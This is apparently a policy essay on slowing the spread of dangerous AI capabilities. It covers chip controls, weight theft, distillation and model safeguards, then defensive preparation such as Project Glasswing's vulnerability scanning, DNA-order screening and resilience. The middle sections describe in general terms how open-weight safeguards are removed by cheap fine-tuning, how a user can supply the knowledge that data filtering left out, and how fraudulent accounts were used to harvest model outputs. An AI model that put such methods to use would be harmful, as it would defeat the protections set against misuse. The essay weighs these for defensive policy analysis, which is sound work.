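The controls seem to have had some effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, the leading Chinese open models with known compute had used roughly a tenth or less of the compute it estimated for GPT-5, though Chinese companies also had other reasons to use less. The controls may have kept China from leading, but its companies still released models that were only four months behind.

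The formula may explain why. If controls and smugglers' fees triple the price of compute, C triples, which adds about seven months at the sixfold rate. That delay may be valuable in a race between two countries at the frontier, but it is worth much less against a group that only needs to download a finished model. Toner makes the same distinction, calling export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

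### Weights and outputs

A company that keeps its weights secret can refuse customers, watch for misuse and withdraw access. It loses these controls if someone copies the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that companies give fewer employees access to the weights and guard against insiders, and that governments share intelligence about hackers. They also propose an international rule against publishing the weights of any model as skilled as an expert virologist.

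They do not try to keep out the best-equipped states because they think doing so could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, who include many Chinese nationals at most American AI companies. They also consider public release a bigger danger than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than a government to use a biological weapon. This is sensible if the aim is to stop terrorists, but it assumes that a state that steals a model will guard it better than the company did.

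Few leaks of model weights are publicly known. In early 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to selected researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. A company may not notice or announce a theft, so the lack of other well-known cases is only weak evidence that thefts are rare.

A rival can also learn from a model without taking its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek openly used it to improve smaller models with the outputs of its own R1. The same month, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

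These are accusations by competitors, and nobody outside the companies can say how much the answers helped. But a company can't sell access to a model without revealing its outputs, so it can make distillation harder and slower but can't prevent it. Some developers have restricted their best models for hacking to a few trusted customers, which gives rivals less to learn from.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their research ideas, which could in principle gain more time than protecting chips. If secrecy about better algorithms slowed the yearly decline from sixfold to threefold, the small group in the example would wait another 2.4 years. Leading developers already publish much less than they did. But this secrecy has the same weakness as Szilard's plan in 1939, because other capable people are working on the same problem and may find the answer themselves.

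### Restrictions on models

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate filters to check users' requests and the model's answers. Hendrycks and colleagues would add identity checks, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not. They point to systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get round their safeguards before one succeeded. That is impressive, but a determined attacker can make that many attempts, so the developer has to notice the attempts and close the account.

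The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off a user's access by closing an account. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a little additional training can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. AISI warns that the safeguards on open models are easy to bypass and that defenders have less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Governments have been slow to respond. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risks does not cover open ones.

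A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit group, and AISI trained models of about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on data from which they had removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon. The models did about as well as unfiltered models on general tests, and they still lacked the dangerous knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. But a filtered model could use the information if someone supplied it in the question, so a user with the right documents could get round the filter.

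Filtering training data is the most promising restriction for open models because it still works after people download the model. It probably works better for biology than for hacking, since finding a flaw in software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. It also works only if every leading open developer does it, because people could otherwise use a model that one company trained on unfiltered data and released.

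### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and the amount of compute strongly affects what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the power of a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between training compute and scores on standard tests. The chip supply is also concentrated. Nvidia dominates design, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the best chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

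The correlation is weaker support than it seems because it shows only that models trained with more compute tend to be better. It doesn't show that a particular ability will keep needing the same amount. The compute needed for a given ability has been falling to a sixth of its previous level each year, but the uranium needed for a bomb has not.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI is useful almost everywhere and is not itself a weapon. They also argue that suppliers cannot reliably withhold any of its inputs, since smugglers already move chips, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Finally, they think a country gains a great deal from even a crude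 first nuclear weapon, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, so a country that cannot get the best model still benefits from the second best.

Supporters of chip controls have a good reply to Horowitz and Kahn, who describe nuclear technology as depending on scarce, geographically concentrated raw materials. Natural uranium is fairly common, and the bottleneck was enrichment. Controls on enrichment leaked too, but they still slowed some important programmes. A factory for advanced chips is probably harder to copy than a plant full of simple centrifuges. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that export controls give a country a window of time, which is all a policy of delay is meant to provide.

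Their third objection is also weaker for particular dangers than for AI in general. A model that can almost guide a novice through making a pathogen may do little harm, while a slightly better one may do a great deal. Where such a threshold exists, withholding the better model has some value even if people have the weaker one.

The opponents' best reply is that a model needs its huge cluster only once, for training, after which anyone with the weights can copy them, whereas every bomb needs its own fissile material. Klyman and Piliero point out that very little can be done to stop an openly released model from spreading. Easy copying and the falling cost of training together seem decisive against relying on chip restrictions to keep a fixed capability from small groups. They are much less of a problem for a government trying to limit how many countries can train the next frontier model.

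Chips still matter after a model has spread, because every running copy needs them. Someone who wants many thousands of copies searching for weaknesses in a country's networks at the same time has to own, rent or hijack a data centre, which is easier to notice than one copy on a modest machine. But one copy is enough to give advice on growing a virus, and no plausible chip control would prevent that.

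## Preparing before a capability spreads

If governments and companies can withhold a dangerous AI capability for only a few months, those months are mainly useful for preparing. For example, a hospital that keeps paper copies of its patients' prescriptions will cope better with a cyberattack, whether or not the attacker uses AI. Such measures can begin before anyone knows who will attack, but they have to reach the places attackers choose, which are often short of money and staff.

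### From capability to harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path to harm into five steps. Someone develops a capability, it becomes available to more users, one of them uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage, which they call the impact. Restricting chips, model weights or dangerous requests affects the first two steps. What Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation takes those steps as given and works on the last three:

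- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder to attempt, or less attractive because of the threat of punishment.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attempt has succeeded.

One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The use is the attempt to break in, the initial harm is the loss of power, and the impact includes the deaths of patients whose hospital equipment stops. Governments can discourage the attempt by agreeing to trace and prosecute attackers across borders. The grid's operator can defend itself by using AI to find and fix flaws in its software and by sharing warnings with other operators. If the power still goes off, backup generators keep the hospitals running, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid can restore power sooner.

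The benefits multiply, because each measure has to deal only with what the earlier ones let through. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers make 100 attempts a year, 20% succeed and each success does $10 million of damage, for a total of $200 million. If avoidance reduces the attempts to 60, defence reduces the success rate to 5% and remedy reduces the damage per success to $4 million, the total falls to $12 million. Defence alone, the most effective of the three, would have left $50 million. Even if cheap AI then multiplied the attempts by ten, the damage with all three measures would be $120 million, still below the original $200 million.

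This calculation assumes that attackers don't adjust, but real attackers may switch to a less protected target. It also treats twenty small disasters as equivalent to one large one, which is reasonable for power cuts but not for pandemics.

### A head start for defenders

Bernardi and colleagues suggested that defenders could take advantage of the gap between the best models and those available to everyone. Defenders with the better model may be able to find and fix flaws before attackers can find them. Anthropic began the largest public trial of this idea on 7 April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic decided not to release it to the public.

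The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also found a flaw in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

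In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and that it estimated a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many people quickly, but a small hospital benefits only if its suppliers fix their software and someone at the hospital installs the update.

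Anthropic later tried to reach more defenders without giving them the model. From August, companies could have a newer Mythos model scan their code, under the plan in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They could receive only a list of flaws and suggested repairs, and could not ask the model to write an attack. In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a scheme with three levels of access. Anthropic and the US government together vet members of the least restricted level, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

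OpenAI announced its own programme, Daybreak, on 11 May. According to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*, OpenAI offered its ordinary GPT-5.5 model for general security work and less restricted versions to verified users. The launch partners included Cisco, Cloudflare and Oracle, and any company could ask for a scan of its software. In an earlier statement quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI had argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

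OpenAI's case for wider access is reasonable, since nobody at an AI company can know every school or water board that needs help. But wider access also gives impostors more chances to pass the checks. By October the two companies' policies had become fairly similar, and both placed fewer restrictions on users who could prove their identity.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

After about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes some quick results in companies' own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Customers of another Anthropic product used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

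The partners' later totals are larger but less complete. A survey of 33 organisations counted about 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the totals, including Anthropic's own finds, were more than 33,000 severe flaws and more than 9,300 patches. Developers had fixed about 28% of the severe flaws if every patch was for one, and a smaller share if some patches were for minor flaws.

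Anthropic's separate scans of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, are easier to follow. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Flaws patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

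Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to work through the remaining 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of the reports will turn out to be wrong or unimportant, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling anyone, so the real backlog is probably smaller. But Anthropic had also listed nearly 38,000 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

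In May, Anthropic said a severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average. At the time, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 severe flaws it had reported to them. If the average covered only patched flaws, it left out those taking the longest to fix. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Critics think the results are even worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats that figure. It is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which is less complete than its dashboard, where the count is 629. Neither figure includes repairs that partners made to their own products. VulnCheck also takes a jump in duplicate reports as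 a sign that others were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reports duplicated Anthropic's own earlier ones.

VulnCheck's evidence on the quality of the reports is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a common program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine. Anthropic reports that outside firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, but it sends many reports to maintainers without that review. A false report takes time that a volunteer could have spent fixing a real flaw.

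A patch protects nobody until people install it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that an attacker could trigger remotely without logging in. An Anthropic researcher reported it, and developers fixed it in mid-October by changing four lines of code. On 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major versions of Linux, were still vulnerable. A security researcher found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw signs that others were already searching for them. Publishing a fix can help attackers in the meantime by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's results with GLM-5.3 and Firefox suggest that attackers can now use this information cheaply.

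Whether the repairs outpaced the spread of similar capability depends on who had to make them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose hacking ability had also impressed Britain's AI Security Institute in April, was already on sale with safeguards. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was ever better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, the partners' head start was smaller than Anthropic believed. It is not clear that any open-weight model had caught up with Mythos Preview by November, so the worst case, in which anyone could download an equivalent, may not have arrived.

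Companies with their own security teams seem to have used the time well, but maintainers of open-source software fell further behind. In mid-October, six months after Glasswing began, OpenAI used an unreleased model to attack the Linux kernel. Hackaday reports that the model produced 948 working attacks for about $1.2 million in usage fees. These attacks work only for someone who already has limited access to a machine, but they show how many flaws remained after six months of work.

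OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative is also meant to turn reported flaws into fixes. ITPro reports that more than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, have joined it. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for similar work. Paying people to check and install fixes may now be more useful than another model that finds flaws.

### Biological defence without inspectors

Software companies knew in April 2026 that a new danger was coming, but a government may get no such warning about a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

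In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about the cause. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The Biological Weapons Convention may still have discouraged other countries from developing such weapons, but its members can't assume that everyone is complying. They also have to consider terrorists, who aren't parties to treaties.

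The convention allows members to prepare by keeping small amounts of dangerous organisms for protective research. Vaccine research can look like weapons work, but better disease monitoring and stocks of masks raise less suspicion.

One of the most promising measures is screening DNA orders. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence will usually buy the DNA from a company that makes it to order. The company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. In Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, this is avoidance because it doesn't change which AI models people have. It is also denial at a later step, since someone with perfect instructions from an AI model would still lack the DNA.

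Screening is far from complete. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 DNA suppliers by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 sent them. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening programs often failed to recognise their DNA. Before publishing, the team worked with the programs' makers on a fix. The improved programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

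American policy has become less certain. A rule due to take effect in 2025 would have required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. In December the European Commission proposed requiring screening in the European Union, and early in 2026 two US senators introduced a bill to require it of American sellers. Until screening rules apply widely, a buyer refused by one company can try another. Buyers could also avoid screening by making DNA on machines in their own laboratories, unless the machines have screening built in.

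If someone releases a pathogen and the outbreak doubles every five days, detecting it 15 days sooner means that one eighth as many people are infected when the response begins. Most laboratory tests detect only a particular disease, so they would miss a new one. Some programmes instead sequence all the genetic material in samples of sewage or from travellers, and look for anything unfamiliar or growing quickly. This is more expensive and needs many samples, because a new virus is at first a tiny part of the mixture. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the main American programme for monitoring sewage from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

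Regulators first approved a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Several governments and health organisations have since adopted a target of 100 days, which they hope to meet by developing vaccines in advance for whole families of viruses and keeping factories ready to make adapted versions. But in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on vaccines that use mRNA, the technology behind the fastest Covid-19 vaccines. Well-fitting masks and better ventilation would help until a vaccine is ready, and people can use them before anyone has identified the pathogen.

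### The argument for resilience

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan make a broad case for this kind of work, which they call resilience. Like Toner, they think a government that relies on denial will need ever more intrusive powers. It might begin by restricting chips, then require licences for new models, and eventually control what researchers may publish. They ask supporters of denial to say in advance where they would stop.

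Such restrictions also affect everyone who would have used the model harmlessly. Resilience helps against attackers whether or not they use AI. Good backups make a hospital safer from criminals of both kinds, and better screening of DNA orders would hinder a skilled biologist as well as a novice with a chatbot. If one defence fails, others may still work, but a policy that relies only on denial could fail after a single discovery that made models much cheaper to train.

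Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the early internet. Teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and self-spreading programs did billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by improving their software and paying people to report flaws, and governments did not limit who could own a computer. The internet became safer, but only after a period that Kapoor and Narayanan accept was painful. They expect AI to bring another such period, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies most at risk.

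Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access to advanced models may help for a short time, so they disagree with supporters of a temporary delay mostly about where to put most of the effort.

The weakest part of their case is that governments have done little of what they recommend. Kapoor and Narayanan call the record "underwhelming". Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they doubt that the US federal government is good at any of this. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because a president can sometimes do it alone. They conclude that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. This is good advice, but following it may take longer than the few months they expect denial to provide. A fair comparison of denial and resilience would count only what governments can actually achieve, which on present evidence is modest for both.

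### Technologies that may have no defence

Preparation also assumes that an adequate defence is possible, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) that it may not always be. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks readers to imagine that nuclear explosions had turned out to be so easy that anyone could cause one with glass, metal and a source of electricity. Physicists did not know beforehand that this was impossible.

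Suppose only one person in ten million would use such a weapon. In a world of eight billion people, that is 800 attackers. If defences stopped 99% of them, the other eight would still destroy eight cities. That success rate would be excellent against bank fraud, but here the remaining attacks would be a catastrophe, and there would be new attackers the next year. No known defence can protect a city from a nuclear explosion inside it, and moving everyone out of the cities would mean giving up much of what people were trying to protect.

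Denial would also have to stop nearly everyone. Bostrom accepts this, and thinks a world with such a technology might survive only with extremely effective policing and global governance. As an example, he describes a system in which everyone wears a device that continuously sends out pictures and sound. Computers check these, and officials do too when something looks suspicious. He does not recommend this outright, and he discusses the danger that a tyrant would use it.

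The strongest objection to relying on lasting denial is that it requires such surveillance. Toner makes much the same point about cheap AI in the uranium comparison. A government able to watch everyone could also suppress its opponents, and nobody could be sure that its successors would be better. Even with this surveillance, people inside the system might get hold of the technology.

Bostrom's argument shows that preparation could fail completely, but not that it will fail for any particular technology. It is also hard to apply, because people may not recognise a black ball until they have drawn it. Most cyberattacks are poor candidates for a black ball, since victims can usually restore their systems. An engineered pandemic is closer to one, although masks, monitoring and vaccines could save many people. Mirror bacteria may be closer still, so it makes sense to concentrate on preventing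 anyone from creating them.

### Protecting the weakest targets in time

For everything else, the practical test is whether the weakest targets can have a working defence in place before the capability reaches people who would misuse it. Let W be the time from the first warning until those people have the capability, D the time needed to develop a defence, and R the time a particular target needs to put it into use. The target is protected in time if

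D + R < W.

Suppose W is seven months and a supplier takes half a month to write a patch. A cloud company that installs it within a week has six months to spare. A hospital may have to wait for the maker of its scanners to approve the change, and then for a night when it can switch the scanners off. If that takes a year, the hospital is exposed for five and a half months, and writing the patch faster would shorten that by less than half a month.

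An average preparation time can hide targets that miss the deadline. If nine targets are ready after one month and the tenth after 13, the average is 2.2 months, well inside the deadline, but an attacker can look for the tenth. Schools, hospitals and small agencies are often among the last to be ready, and an AI model that searches automatically for unpatched systems makes them easier to find.

The inequality also gives a way to value delay. A restriction that adds six months to W may prevent a great deal of harm if hospitals use the time to install defences. If R is 12 months because a hospital has nobody to do the work, paying for a technician could cut R to three months. That would help more than the six-month delay, and it would also help with the next flaw.

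In biology, D is often the larger part. If a vaccine takes 326 days to develop, nearly everyone is unprotected for most of the first year, so governments need masks and monitoring in place before they know what the disease is. The slowest users matter differently here, because an outbreak in a country without vaccines or monitoring can spread to countries that have both.

Governments can measure R without waiting for the next AI model. They could check, for example, how many hospitals haven't installed software fixes released more than a month ago, or how long a district laboratory takes to report an unfamiliar infection. The slowest tenth of the results would show where money for preparation should go first.
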